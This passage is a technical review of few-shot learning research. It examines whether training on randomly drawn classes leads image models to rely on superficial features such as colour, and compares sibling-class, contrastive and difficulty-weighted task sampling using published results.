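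Even before training, colour could be read perfectly from the last convolutional layers, shape less well and texture least well. When colour and shape both predicted the label perfectly, the trained networks represented colour almost perfectly and shape much less well. In some layers of AlexNet, shape was even harder to read than in the untrained network. When shape and texture were the two cues, the trained networks represented shape better than texture. In both cases, they better represented the cue that was easier to read before training, as in the example with $a$ and $b$.

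A network can rely more on an easy cue than on a harder one that is more reliable. In a second experiment, the inputs were strings of 32 zeros and ones. A single linear layer could read the easy cue, while the hard cue required combining several digits. The hard cue agreed with the label 90% of the time, but the network still relied more on the easy cue when the easy cue agreed only 80% of the time.

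This goes beyond the gradient argument, which applies only when the easy cue removes nearly all the error. But there were only 256 training examples, so the network may have memorised the fifty or so exceptions. Features that the networks didn't rely on could often still be partly decoded, so a network can stop using a feature without erasing it. None of these networks was a few-shot model, and colour and shape rarely correlate so perfectly in photographs.

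### Feature suppression in contrastive learning

Contrastive learning is closer to few-shot training, although it uses no labels. SimCLR, a widely used method from 2020, makes two altered copies of each picture by cropping it and shifting its colours. The network must match each copy with its partner among copies of many other pictures. *CrossTransformers* (Doersch, Gupta and Zisserman, 2020) points out that this amounts to a few-shot task in which every picture is its own class. If a Prototypical Network uses cosine distance, the two losses are identical. The gradient therefore shrinks in the same way once an easy cue identifies the partner.

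In *Intriguing Properties of Contrastive Losses*, Chen, Luo and Li (2020) tested this with images that each contained two handwritten digits. They kept one digit at 20 by 20 pixels and enlarged the other. After training, they measured how well a linear classifier could recognise the small digit from the network's frozen features. The temperature in the table is a setting of the loss, and a lower value puts more weight on the most similar wrong answers.

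| Size of the other digit (pixels) | 20 | 40 | 50 | 60 | 80 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimCLR, temperature 0.2 | 98.7% | 98.3% | 87.5% | 24.9% | 20.3% |
| SimCLR, temperature 0.05 | 97.8% | 96.2% | 96.5% | 88.5% | 39.9% |
| Training with labels | 99.1% | 99.2% | 99.2% | 99.1% | 99.0% |
| Untrained network | 16.5% | 16.6% | 16.6% | 16.6% | 16.5% |

When its neighbour was largest, the small digit was barely more recognisable than in an untrained network. Training with labels kept accuracy at about 99%, so the images still showed the small digit clearly enough.

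In another experiment, Chen, Luo and Li attached the same random number to both copies of each picture. On small photographs, fewer than 15 bits were enough for the network to ignore the photographs completely. Fifteen bits allow about 32,000 different numbers, so in a batch of a thousand pictures the number alone nearly always identifies the other copy. The extra bits did much less harm to a variational autoencoder, which has to reconstruct its input. Chen, Luo and Li acknowledge that these datasets are deliberately artificial, and few natural photographs contain such a perfect identifier.

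Harder comparisons can improve the features that easy comparisons suppress, but they can also weaken others. Robinson, Sun and colleagues (2021), in *Can contrastive learning avoid shortcut solutions?*, trained SimCLR on Hermann and Lampinen's shape, texture and colour images. They varied the difficulty by changing the temperature or by choosing more similar pictures for comparison. With easy comparisons, the networks represented colour well but shape and texture badly, and harder comparisons improved shape and texture but made colour worse. Across 33 networks with different settings, those with lower training loss recognised colour better but shape and texture worse.

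Robinson and colleagues also prove that some models with the lowest possible contrastive loss capture a given feature while others discard it. If all the pictures in every comparison share a feature, every lowest-loss model discards it. The proof makes the idealised assumptions that comparisons are unlimited and that features are independent and evenly spread. Something similar could plausibly happen in few-shot training, because a model can learn to tell dog breeds apart without keeping whatever separates dogs from pianos. Doersch and colleagues saw something like this in Prototypical Networks, which did poorly at coarse recognition when all their training tasks were fine-grained, so they made half of the tasks fine-grained and drew the classes for the rest uniformly.

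The trade-off can be avoided. Robinson and colleagues propose a method that makes the correct match look less similar and the wrong ones more similar by a fixed amount $\varepsilon$. This subtracts $2\varepsilon/\tau$ from the margin, where $\tau$ is the temperature. With $\varepsilon = 0.1$ and $\tau = 0.05$, a margin of 9 becomes 5, and the probability of the wrong answer rises from 0.00012 to 0.0067, which makes the gradient about 54 times larger without changing the pictures. Combined with the ordinary loss, the method improved recognition of colour, shape and texture at every temperature tested. The gain on 100 ImageNet classes was much smaller, from 80.4% to at most 81.1%.

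*Fisher Contrastive Learning to Mitigate Feature Suppression* (2026), a case study in diagnosing a form of leukaemia, defines an embedding as suppressing features if it misses at least one feature from a chosen target family. This definition is more useful than asking whether an embedding has lost "features" in general, because every embedding loses something.

### Broad and narrow labels

A network trained on broad labels such as "dog" and "cat" never has to tell two breeds apart, and one trained on random few-shot tasks rarely has to. Experiments on how broad the labels are, known as label granularity, are therefore relevant to few-shot training, and they use far more realistic images than the experiments with digits and coloured shapes.

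Hong, Cui and colleagues (2024), in *Why Fine-grained Labels in Pretraining Benefit Generalization?*, analyse a simplified case mathematically. Suppose there are 100 breeds of cat, every training picture of a cat shows the typical ears, and each breed also has a distinctive coat. If the label is just "cat", every cat picture strengthens the network's response to ears, but only one in 100 strengthens its response to a particular coat. When the response to ears has brought the loss close to zero, the response to each coat is still about 100 times weaker than the response to ears. If the labels name the breeds, ears and coat appear equally often within each class, and the network learns both. Both networks classify ordinary cats correctly, but only the one trained on breeds can also classify a close-up of fur. The proof covers a two-layer network and assumes that the features are unrelated.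 The result depends on how often a feature occurs, not on how simple it is, which fits the suggestion in *Position*.

Hong, Cui and colleagues also trained a vision transformer on 12.7 million ImageNet photographs, using either the original labels or broader WordNet categories. They then tested each version on the 1,000 standard ImageNet classes, once after training only a linear classifier on the frozen backbone and once after retraining the whole network.

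| Classes in pretraining | Frozen backbone | Whole network retrained |
|---|---|---|
| 21,843 | 81.5% | 82.5% |
| 2,281 | 75.7% | 80.3% |
| 519 | 69.0% | 77.5% |
| 160 | 63.7% | 75.5% |
| 38 | 57.4% | 72.8% |

Broader labels clearly left the backbone less able to separate narrow classes. But part of the gap arises because the 21,843 original labels include nearly all of the 1,000 test classes. The network trained with only 38 labels still reached 57.4% accuracy, compared with 0.1% for guessing, so it had learned a great deal that its labels didn't require. Retraining reduced the gap between the top and bottom rows from 24 points to 10, but it used a large labelled dataset that a few-shot learner doesn't have.

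Training on finer labels can help even when the test uses broad categories, as *The Advantage of Fine-Grained Training* (2025) also describes. Hong, Cui and colleagues tested a network on 11 broad groups from iNaturalist, a collection of photographs of living things. Its error rate was 5.25% after pretraining on the same 11 groups and 4.79% after pretraining on 1,103 narrower ones. Using 6,485 narrow groups brought no further gain, with an error rate of 4.84%. Dividing the images into classes at random raised the error rate above 6%. Narrow classes therefore help when they correspond to consistent visual differences, not simply because there are more of them.

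Easier training tasks may not always leave a model with superficial features. In *Extremely coarse learning objectives induce human-aligned representations in AI vision models*, Mehta and Bonner (2026) replaced the 1,000 ImageNet labels with between 2 and 64 broad classes. Networks trained on as few as eight classes had representations that resembled activity in higher visual areas of human and monkey brains at least as closely as those of 1,000-class networks. They also matched people's judgements of which objects look alike better than any other model in the comparison, including CLIP.

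The judgements covered 1,854 kinds of object, so they are little evidence of whether these networks could separate two breeds of terrier. But they do show that training on broad classes need not produce a network that sorts objects by colour. Mehta and Bonner had taken the eight classes from the main axes of variation in an existing network's embeddings. When they instead divided the images by raw pixels, so that the classes differed in things like brightness and contrast, the resulting networks resembled the brain less than an untrained network did. It seems to matter whether a superficial rule can separate the classes. Each of the eight classes mixed hundreds of thousands of varied photographs, so no simple colour rule would have worked. A few-shot class such as "lemon" is much more uniform.

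### Supervision collapse

Doersch and colleagues describe a related problem, supervision collapse, that harder classes don't necessarily solve. A network that learns to name its training classes may discard everything else about an image, including what it would need to recognise new classes. They took images of novel ImageNet classes and looked up their nearest neighbours in the embedding of a Prototypical Network. Only 5% of the neighbours belonged to the right class, though this is far above chance because the search pool included the training classes as well as the novel ones. One screw matched several hammers, and a bassoon matched letter openers. Many of the errors clustered in a single wrong training class.

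To address this, they turned half of the training tasks into SimCLR tasks, in which the network must tell individual images apart. The table shows the effect on a Prototypical Network trained only on ImageNet.

| Test dataset | Without SimCLR tasks | With SimCLR tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Omniglot characters | 49.9% | 68.5% |
| Traffic signs | 54.4% | 58.1% |
| Aircraft | 56.5% | 58.0% |
| Birds | 72.8% | 74.1% |
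| Fungi | 42.2% | 40.7% |

ImageNet puts all commercial aircraft in one class, so training on the ordinary labels doesn't require a network to distinguish one airliner from another. Doersch and colleagues take a small improvement on aircraft, 1.5 points, as a sign that the SimCLR tasks recovered lost features. But the benefits of these tasks depended on the batch normalisation setting. With a different setting, SimCLR tasks lowered accuracy on birds from 71.7% to 60.9%. Cropping and colour shifts without the task of telling images apart made results worse on almost every dataset.

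Half of the ordinary tasks in these experiments were already fine-grained. A network trained on sibling tasks can therefore learn what separates its training classes without learning the details that vary within each class.

The way a network compares images mattered much more. The CrossTransformer, introduced in the same paper, matches parts of the query with corresponding parts of the support images, while a Prototypical Network compares one summary of each whole image. Without any SimCLR tasks, the CrossTransformer reached 79.7% on aircraft, compared with 51.6% for a Prototypical Network. Both trained on the same classes, so the classes can't explain the 28-point difference. Many features that seem to be missing may instead be lost when a network reduces the whole image to one list of numbers.

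### Making a feature necessary

The best causal evidence comes from Tonmoy (2026), *Discriminative Axis, Not Data Volume*, which studied a contrastive model that matches audio clips with captions. Adding a large amount of speech to the training data raised the model's accuracy at recognising spoken words from 13.3% to 89.4%, but lowered its accuracy at recognising emotions from 34.8% to 21.1%. Words alone were enough to tell most of the new clips apart, so the model could match them with their captions without using tone of voice.

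Tonmoy then continued the training in two ways. One used 7,442 clips in which actors speak the same twelve sentences with different emotions. Accuracy on emotions rose to 50.8%, while accuracy on words fell to 84.5%. The other used 29,428 clips with captions that mention vocal emotions or sounds. One caption describes a man yelling with ducks in the background, and the ducks were enough to identify the clip. After the same number of passes through the data, accuracy on emotions had changed by less than a tenth of a percentage point.

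These two collections differ in many ways, so Tonmoy also kept the second set of recordings and changed only how training used their captions. When the captions differed mainly in emotion, accuracy on emotions rose by an average of 8.9 points over three runs. Grouping clips from similar scenes had no such effect. This suggests that putting similar image classes in the same task isn't enough if the background still separates them, as with the huskies in snow and the malamutes on lawns.

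### Why the pressure may not disappear

The factor of 4,000 describes gradients, and a small gradient doesn't always mean a small change in the weights. Adam, a widely used optimiser, divides each weight's step by the recent size of its gradients. In the two-number example, it would raise $a$ and $b$ by roughly equal amounts instead of equal percentages, and $b$ would be about 1.6 when the total margin reached 9. Real networks spread each feature over many weights, so Adam's correction may be less effective there. Adam didn't help in *Gradient Starvation*'s experiment with points in a plane.

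The loss matters too. *Scalable, Transferable Meta-network for Data Selection Requires a Different Loss* (2026) compares two losses for a network that learns to select training data. With one, the network kept favouring easy features after the model had largely fitted them, while with the other it could shift to harder features that explained the remaining error.

Meta-training may itself favour more general rules, because a rule has to work in many different tasks. *Convolutional Neural Networks Can (Meta-)Learn the Same-Different Relation* (2025) trained the same networks on the same images with MAML instead of ordinary gradient descent, and found signs that this pushed the deeper ones towards a more abstract rule. Training on varied tasks should discourage rules that work for only a few classes, but it does less to discourage a rule like "choose the nearest overall colour", which works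 in most random tasks. *SpurAudio* (2026) even suggests that meta-training may corrupt features with shortcuts specific to individual tasks.

Pretraining can make this question less important. If $b$ is already 3 when meta-training begins, the network can separate siblings by shape from the start, and the tiny gradients from easy tasks will hardly change that.

Finally, random tasks are not all easy. If colour fails completely for one query in 100 and gives a margin of 9 for the others, the average value of $q$ is 0.005, and the gap between random and sibling tasks shrinks from a factor of 4,000 to about 100. The small networks of 2017 got about half of their 1-shot answers wrong on novel classes, so they were probably far from a margin of 9 on many training queries too. In the two-class example, if one task in 4,000 contains two siblings of the same colour that differ in shape as much as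 boats and televisions do, those rare tasks contribute about as much gradient for shape as all the others together. How much a model learns about shape from random tasks therefore depends heavily on how often they contain such pairs.

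## Do models trained on randomly drawn classes fail on sibling classes?

If a model learns too little about fine distinctions from random tasks, training it on sibling tasks should help it do better on sibling classes. Agarwal and Singh tested this by training the same two methods on different kinds of task and giving every model the same tests. The studies of test difficulty did not make this comparison.

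### Three ways to draw the training tasks

Agarwal and Singh built their own dataset because most classes in miniImageNet are too different from one another. They chose 15 WordNet nodes that each had 15 to 25 ImageNet classes below them, and drew ten classes from each node. The ten motor vehicle classes, for example, include mopeds and cabs. The dataset has 150 classes with 100 photographs each, for a total of 15,000 images, a quarter as many as miniImageNet.

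They trained MAML and Prototypical Networks on 5-way 5-shot tasks in three ways. Random training used only random tasks, sibling training used only tasks drawn from within a single cluster, and mixed training used either kind with equal probability. They then measured each model's average accuracy on 1,600 test tasks, repeating the measurement as they raised the share of sibling tasks from zero to one.

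The paper reports the results only in curves and prose. The accuracy of MAML trained on randomly drawn classes "drops drastically" as sibling tasks become more common. MAML trained on sibling classes loses a little accuracy on random tasks, and mixed training keeps accuracy stable throughout. Prototypical Networks trained on randomly drawn classes also lose accuracy steeply, but those trained on sibling classes do well on both kinds of task, about as well as those with mixed training.

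Agarwal and Singh conclude that training on randomly drawn classes makes models rely on superficial features, and they recommend an even mix of tasks. But they started from a second hypothesis as well, that training works best when the training tasks resemble the test tasks. If so, a model trained on randomly drawn classes would do worse on sibling classes even if it did not rely on superficial features.

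### What a shortcut predicts and what a mismatch predicts

Each curve contains less information than it seems to. If a model's accuracy is $a_R$ on random tasks and $a_S$ on sibling tasks, its expected accuracy on a test with a share $h$ of sibling tasks is

$$A(h) = (1-h)\,a_R + h\,a_S$$

This is a straight line between two numbers, so the points in between add no evidence. The useful comparison is between models at the same end of the graph, where the test tasks are identical. The differences that matter are how much sibling training gains on sibling tasks and how much it loses on random tasks, relative to random training.

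| Explanation | Gain on sibling tasks | Loss on random tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Sibling tasks are harder for every model | none | none |
| Random training rewards shortcuts | yes | little or none |
| Train-test mismatch | yes | yes |

The shortcut account predicts that sibling training should do little or no harm on random tasks, because features that separate two breeds of dog should also help to separate a dog from a boat. The results for Prototypical Networks fit this account better. If mismatch were the main problem, mixed training should clearly beat sibling training on random tasks, but the paper describes the two as similar. This is a little surprising, since Doersch and colleagues found that Prototypical Networks became poor at coarse recognition when all their training tasks were fine-grained. Perhaps separating siblings within 15 varied clusters requires enough different features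 to separate the clusters as well.

MAML fits the mismatch account better. Random tasks are normally easier than sibling tasks, so a model trained on sibling tasks whose accuracy drops on random ones has probably become specialised. MAML can also specialise through its starting weights, which may suit one kind of task but be too far from the solutions of the other for its adaptation steps to reach. Kumar, Deleu and Bengio (2022) similarly suggest in *The Effect of Diversity in Meta-Learning* that dissimilar classes may be easy for methods that compare distances but hard for methods that adapt by gradient steps.

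Setlur, Li and Smith (2021) argue in *Two Sides of Meta-Learning Evaluation* that training and test tasks come from different distributions in nearly every few-shot benchmark. This is true even when classes are split at random into base and novel classes, because training tasks use only the base classes and test tasks use only the novel ones. When they drew both sets of tasks from one distribution, using handwriting and photographs of shoes, Prototypical Networks ranked first or joint first among the methods tested, compared with third of four on miniImageNet. The datasets differ in other ways too, but the change in ranking is a reason not to attribute every poor result on new tasks to bad features.

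### How steep a fall does a shortcut need?

The steep fall under random training isn't enough to show that the model learned a shortcut. Suppose sibling tasks lower every model's accuracy by 15 points, and an unfamiliar kind of task lowers it by 20. A randomly trained model then loses both amounts, 35 points in all, when it moves to sibling tasks. A model trained on sibling tasks loses only 5 when it moves to random tasks, because it loses 20 points to unfamiliarity but gains 15 from the easier tasks. These invented numbers reproduce the steep fall and the small drop in the MAML curves without any shortcut.

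In this example, though, the model with mixed training should still lose 15 points on sibling tasks from difficulty alone, since it trained on both kinds of task. Agarwal and Singh call its accuracy stable. If they mean that its accuracy was the same on both kinds, sibling tasks weren't harder for this model, and the explanation based on difficulty and mismatch fails.

It would be odd if accuracy stayed flat as classes became more similar, because Prototypical Networks lost about 21 points between the coarsest and the most fine-grained quartile of better-tieredImageNet. *How Does the Task Landscape Affect MAML Performance?* (Collins, Mokhtari and Shakkottai, 2020) reports a closer comparison, in which MAML was trained on an equal mix of easy and hard Omniglot tasks. Each task had five characters, drawn from five different alphabets in the easy tasks and from one alphabet in the hard tasks.

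| Alphabets in the test | Easy tasks | Hard tasks | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same as in training | 99.2% | 96.0% | 3.2 points |
| New | 98.0% | 81.2% | 16.8 points |

With one exception, mixed training made hard tasks nearly as easy as the others only on alphabets that MAML had seen in training. When Collins and colleagues drew the hard training tasks only from Sanskrit and the hard test tasks only from Bengali, accuracy on the Bengali tasks was 95.4%. Hard tasks can therefore be nearly as easy as the others even with new classes, at least if they resemble the training classes closely enough.

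Agarwal and Singh don't make clear which classes they held back for testing. Their paper describes the training tasks as coming from the 150 classes and mentions no separate set. If the test used the same classes, a model trained on sibling classes might have just learned the ten members of each cluster, and its results would be little evidence that it can learn new classes.

If they did hold classes back, how they did it also matters. A 5-way sibling task needs five classes from one cluster, so dividing every cluster between training and testing would leave exactly five of its classes on each side. Sibling training would then have only 15 different sets of classes, repeated with different photographs. Holding back five whole clusters instead would leave 2,520 sets for training, but it would also make the test harder, because the model would not have been trained on any close relatives of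 the test classes.

### Random tasks contain many sibling pairs

The name "random task" suggests five unrelated classes, but with only 15 clusters that is true of barely half of them. For the full pool of 150 classes, the number of possible random tasks, counting each set of five classes once, is

$$\binom{150}{5} = 591{,}600{,}030$$

and the number of sibling tasks is

$$15 \times \binom{10}{5} = 3{,}780$$

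Only one random task in about 157,000 is a full sibling task. In a training run of 60,000 random tasks, the chance of meeting even one is about a third. Partial overlaps are far more common:

| Classes in a random task | Share of tasks |
|---|---|
| Five different clusters | 50.8% |
| One sibling pair | 41.5% |
| Two separate sibling pairs | 4.7% |
| Three or more from one cluster | 3.0% |

About 49% of random tasks contain at least one sibling pair, but the average is only 0.6 sibling pairs per task, because each of a task's ten pairs of classes has a 9 in 149 chance of being siblings. In a sibling task, all ten pairs are siblings, about 17 times as many. For a single query image in a random task, the correct class has a sibling among the four wrong answers 22% of the time.

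Random training on this dataset therefore provides some pressure to learn fine distinctions. By the gradient argument, even rare pairs of similar-looking classes can contribute much of the remaining gradient, and here 22% of queries have a sibling among their wrong answers. Some siblings are easy to tell apart, so that figure is an upper limit on how often fine features are needed to separate siblings. Still, if random training left the models with only superficial features, the rarity of siblings alone can't explain it.

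Training tasks with more classes would include more siblings without using WordNet. In a 20-way random task from the same pool, 72% of query images would have at least one sibling among the wrong answers. Snell and colleagues found that Prototypical Networks did better on 5-way miniImageNet tests after 20-way training than after 5-way training. They conjecture that the larger tasks force the network to make finer distinctions. If every mismatch between training and testing hurt accuracy, 5-way training would have done better, since it matches the test. But they also found it usually best to use the same number of labelled images per class in training and testing, so some mismatches do seem to matter.

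### Fewer combinations of classes

Sibling training also offers much less variety. It has 3,780 possible sets of classes instead of nearly 592 million, and compares only 675 of the 11,175 possible pairs. Both kinds of training can use all the same classes and photographs, but they differ in which classes appear together.

If variety helps, this put sibling training at a disadvantage, which makes its results on sibling tasks more impressive. But variety may matter little. Kumar and colleagues trained models repeatedly on a single batch of random tasks (only 32 tasks for Prototypical Networks), with new photographs of the same classes each time, and got accuracy close to that of ordinary random training.

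The differences between methods are also evidence against variety as the main explanation. *Towards Task Sampler Learning for Meta-Learning* (2023) reports that less varied training often suits MAML, while more varied training suits Prototypical Networks. If variety were the main explanation, sibling training should have hurt Prototypical Networks more than MAML, but Agarwal and Singh saw the reverse. The comparison is loose because repeating a few random tasks reduces variety in a different way from drawing sibling classes.

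### The same fall without colour or background

No one seems to have directly replicated Agarwal and Singh's experiment, but several studies test parts of it and report numerical results. Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Expert Training*, used Meta-SGD, a variant of MAML that also learns the size of its adaptation steps. They trained it on random tasks drawn from sketches of the tieredImageNet classes, then tested it on three kinds of 5-way 5-shot task.

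| Test classes | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Each from a different broad category | 81.9% |
| Drawn at random | 67.5% |
| All from one broad category | 58.6% |

Accuracy fell by 23 points between the top and bottom rows, but 58.6% is still nearly three times chance, so "fail" is too strong a word. Colour and scenery are unlikely to explain the drop, since sketches contain little of either. The model could have relied on another cue, such as a crude outline, but the difficulty of the tasks may be enough to explain the drop. These two explanations can't be separated because Zhou and colleagues didn't train a model only on tasks from a single category.

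The middle row is lower than one might expect from "easy" random tasks. The test set has 160 classes in only eight broad categories. If the categories were equal in size, 78% of random tasks would contain at least two classes from the same category.

Agarwal and Singh didn't test which cues their models used either, for instance by removing backgrounds or recolouring objects. Errors on sibling tasks don't always suggest that a model relied on an obvious cue. Basu and colleagues found that a Prototypical Network with a 12-layer backbone often confused malamutes with Dalmatians. A model that relied on a superficial cue such as coat pattern should have told the two breeds apart, because only Dalmatians have spots.

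### Training that never separates siblings

Randomly drawn tasks sometimes require a model to tell sibling classes apart. Bukchin, Schwartz and colleagues (2020), in *Fine-grained Angular Contrastive Learning with Coarse Labels*, studied what happens when training never requires this. They used 17 groups of living things from ImageNet, each with four subclasses, and trained a 50-layer network to name only the group. Then they gave it one labelled image of each subclass. These subclasses had appeared in training, labelled only by group, whereas novel classes are usually absent from training.

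The network identified the correct group 81.4% of the time. When choosing among the four subclasses of a single group, it was right 37.0% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. A network trained on the same images without labels, using the contrastive method MoCo v2, reached 47.7% on the subclasses but only 27.4% on the groups. The photographs therefore contained enough information for a network to do better than 37% on the subclasses, but the first network had not learned to use it from the group labels.

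But training on group labels didn't remove all the information that distinguishes subclasses. Bukchin and colleagues also trained a network on the same labels with extra layers between the backbone and the final classifier, then removed those layers for the few-shot test. Accuracy on subclasses rose from 37.0% to 46.6%, probably because the extra layers discarded most of the detail that was lost, so the backbone kept more. However, accuracy on the groups fell to 50.8%.

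The more recent *Twofold Debiasing Enhances Fine-Grained Learning with Coarse Labels* (Zhao, Jin and colleagues, 2025) supports this interpretation. Zhao and colleagues froze a network trained on broad labels, then used fine labels to train a new classifier on each layer's output. The intermediate layers still did well at fine-grained recognition, but the information faded with depth, with the largest loss in the deepest layer. They attribute this loss to simplicity bias. A few-shot model trained on randomly drawn classes could similarly have features useful for telling sibling classes apart that never reach its final embedding, though nobody has run this test on Agarwal and Singh's models.

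Finer training labels can also help on tasks with randomly drawn classes. Bukchin and colleagues trained on tieredImageNet using either 20 broad categories or the 351 original classes. On 5-way 1-shot tasks with new classes, accuracy was 61.6% with the broad labels and 70.2% with the fine ones. The shortcut account predicts such a gain, and it can't be explained just by models doing better on the kinds of task they were trained on. However, the gain could also come from having many more classes to learn from.

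### When "hard" means something else

Hard training tasks may help for reasons unrelated to superficial features. In another experiment, Collins and colleagues made tasks hard by changing their format. Easy tasks had two classes with ten labelled images each, and hard tasks had 20 classes with one image each. They drew the tasks from CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs, and trained MAML with different proportions of hard tasks.

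| Hard tasks in training | Accuracy on easy tests | Accuracy on hard tests |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 84.6% | 21.7% |
| 50% | 84.3% | 17.9% |
| 1% | 85.0% | 11.8% |

Training almost entirely on hard tasks barely reduced accuracy on the easy ones, but training almost entirely on easy tasks nearly halved accuracy on the hard ones. The shortcut account predicts this pattern for sibling training, yet the classes were no more alike in the hard tasks than in the easy ones. Larger tasks require finer distinctions, as Snell and colleagues suggest, but MAML may also need training in adapting to 20 classes from single images, whatever features it has.

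*How to Distribute Data across Tasks for Meta-learning?* (Cioba, Bromberg and colleagues, 2021) comes closer to comparing random tasks with sibling tasks, again using MAML. The easy tasks were the standard random ones from CIFAR-FS, a few-shot version of CIFAR-100. In a hard task, all five classes came from one of three categories: animals, vegetation, or objects and scenes. These categories are much broader than Agarwal and Singh's clusters, so a hard task could still contain very different animals.

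Cioba and colleagues trained separate models on easy and hard tasks and found lower accuracy on the hard ones. With a fixed number of labelled images, hard tasks also worked best with more images per class, and therefore fewer tasks. But they tested each model only on the kind of task it was trained on, so we can't tell from these results whether training on hard tasks helps on easy ones, or vice versa.

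Cioba and colleagues also trained models on 333 easy and 333 hard tasks together and tested them on an equal mix. They kept the total at about 50,000 images and varied how many went to each kind of task. Accuracy was slightly higher when the easy tasks got more of the images. They suggest that what a model learns from easy tasks carries over to hard ones, so extra labels would help more on the easy tasks.

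This result counts against the view that easy tasks teach mainly shortcuts, because if they did, the extra images should have been more useful in the hard tasks. It doesn't directly contradict Agarwal and Singh, since the number of hard tasks stayed the same and the model always trained on some of them. Cioba and colleagues also found that extra images were more useful in easy tasks when they made the hard tasks hard by giving each image a 20% chance of a random label, but this was simply because the easy tasks had more reliable labels.

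## Does training on harder tasks help in larger comparisons?

Agarwal and Singh's advice to train on an even mix of random and sibling tasks rests on two methods and one dataset of 15,000 images. Larger studies have tried other ways of choosing training tasks, with up to eleven methods on the standard datasets. Most of them define hard tasks by the model's errors rather than by WordNet. In these comparisons, training only on hard tasks sometimes beats random training by several points, but it also loses often, and covering the whole range of difficulty has usually been safer. If models mainly learned shortcuts from easy tasks, training only on hard tasks should have won clearly.

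### Choosing classes that the model confuses

Halfway through training, telling a dog from a laptop may teach a model almost nothing. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Adaptive Task Sampling for Meta-Learning*, therefore make the sampling program favour pairs of classes that the model still mixes up. The program keeps a number $C(i,j)$ for every pair of base classes, starting at 1. After each task, it updates the pairs that appeared in it:

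$$C(i,j) \leftarrow C(i,j)^{\tau}\, e^{\alpha \bar p(i,j)}$$

Here $\bar p(i,j)$ is the average probability that the model gives to class $j$ for images of class $i$, plus the average probability it gives to $i$ for images of $j$. $\alpha$ controls how strongly new errors count, and $\tau$ controls how quickly old ones lose weight. The program then draws a set of classes with a probability based on the product of $C$ over all pairs in the set. It starts with one pair and adds classes one at a time, favouring those the model confuses with the classes already chosen.

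For example, suppose $\alpha$ is 1 and $\tau$ is 0.5. For a pair of classes that the model never confuses, $C$ stays at 1. If the model can rule out the other three classes but must guess between the two in the pair, $\bar p$ is 1 and $C$ rises towards $e^2$, or about 7.4. A task with that pair becomes 7.4 times as likely as a task with no confusable pair. If every pair among three classes has this value, a task with all three becomes about 400 times as likely.

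How hard a class is to recognise depends on the other classes in the task, so sampling individually difficult classes would not have the same effect. A corgi is hard to recognise next to an Akita and a poodle, but easy next to a car. On CIFAR-FS, the pairwise sampler tended to pick visually similar classes, such as small animals and insects in the wild, while random sampling picked classes with distinctive shapes or colours.

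The table shows 5-way accuracy on miniImageNet with a four-layer backbone. Reptile is a simpler method related to MAML, and MAML++ is a refined version of MAML. The margins are 95% intervals over 1,000 random test tasks.

| Method | 1-shot, random | 1-shot, adaptive | 5-shot, random | 5-shot, adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matching Networks | 48.3 ± 0.8 | 49.6 ± 0.8 | 62.3 ± 0.7 | 63.2 ± 0.8 |
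| Prototypical Networks | 44.2 ± 0.8 | 47.1 ± 0.8 | 63.9 ± 0.7 | 64.8 ± 0.7 |
| Reptile | 46.1 ± 0.8 | 47.6 ± 0.8 | 63.6 ± 0.7 | 64.6 ± 0.7 |
| MAML | 48.3 ± 0.6 | 49.7 ± 0.9 | 64.1 ± 0.7 | 65.4 ± 0.7 |
| MAML++ | 50.6 ± 0.8 | 52.3 ± 0.8 | 68.2 ± 0.7 | 69.2 ± 0.7 |

Every method improved, mostly by one to two points. The intervals account for variation in which test tasks were drawn but not for variation in training, though it would be surprising if chance alone improved all five methods. The benefit remained with a 12-layer backbone, where Prototypical Networks went from 59.3% to 61.1% in 1-shot tasks and from 75.6% to 76.8% in 5-shot tasks.

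Adding more random classes to each training task seems to help at least as much as choosing five classes carefully, and it may be easier. Liu and colleagues trained Prototypical Networks on five-class tasks. Snell and colleagues used more classes per training task and reported 49.4% and 68.2%, both higher than the adaptive figures in the table. The comparison is rough because the two groups used different code.

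Liu and colleagues also reversed the sampler so that it favoured pairs the model could already tell apart. MAML++ scored 50.9% on 1-shot tasks, compared with 50.6% with random sampling. If easy tasks encouraged the model to rely on superficial cues, even easier ones should have lowered its accuracy. However, random tasks may already be so easy that reversing the sampler changed little.

The gains have not appeared consistently in other researchers' experiments. *Towards Task Sampler Learning for Meta-Learning* tested the same sampler with eleven methods and four datasets, and the sampler beat random sampling in only 19 of 39 comparisons. The accuracy of Prototypical Networks on miniImageNet was 48.3% with the sampler, down from 49.3% with random sampling.

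### Easy tasks first, hard tasks later

Zhou and colleagues, who trained Meta-SGD on sketches, wanted to use hard tasks without starting with them. They draw tasks at random but weight them differently within each batch. They score a task's hardness by its two most similar classes, using a measure of statistical dependence between the classes' features. For the first quarter or third of training, a task's weight is inversely proportional to its hardness, and after that it is directly proportional. If a batch has two tasks with hardness 1 and 4, the easier one gets 80% of the weight at first and 20% later.

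On miniImageNet, this schedule raised Meta-SGD's 1-shot accuracy from 49.5 ± 1.8% to 50.6 ± 1.7% and its 5-shot accuracy from 63.9 ± 1.6% to 67.4 ± 1.7%. But putting the hard tasks first also raised 5-shot accuracy, to 65.3 ± 1.4%, so some of the gain may come from unequal weights rather than from the order. Zhou and colleagues also tried a strict version based on WordNet, in which each task's classes came from different broad categories early in training and from a single one later. It scored 48.2% in 1-shot tasks and 64.6% in 5-shot tasks, close to ordinary training. They suspect that its tasks were too uniformly easy or hard.

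Unlike most studies of task sampling, theirs also tested similar classes separately. These are the results for 5-way 5-shot tasks with sketches:

| Test classes | Random training | Easy-to-hard training | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each from a different broad category | 81.9 ± 1.7 | 84.7 ± 1.5 | 2.8 |
| Drawn at random | 67.5 ± 1.6 | 68.3 ± 1.6 | 0.9 |
| All from one broad category | 58.6 ± 2.7 | 63.0 ± 2.7 | 4.4 |

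The largest gain is on the most similar classes, as the shortcut account predicts. I would not lean on it heavily, though.

The gain on random tasks is smaller than the other two gains, although it should lie between them because random tasks are intermediate in difficulty. If the margins are 95% intervals, the 4.4-point gain has a margin of about 3.8 points. The improvement on very different classes also suggests that the schedule made the model somewhat better in general, rather than specifically teaching it fine distinctions.

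### Weighting tasks by their difficulty

The most systematic comparison is *Uniform Sampling over Episode Difficulty* (Arnold, Dhillon and colleagues, 2021), which defines a task's difficulty as the model's loss on the query images. Across random tasks, difficulty roughly follows a bell curve with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$. Tasks that are hard for one method or network also tend to be hard for others.

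Their program keeps drawing tasks at random but multiplies each task's loss by a weight

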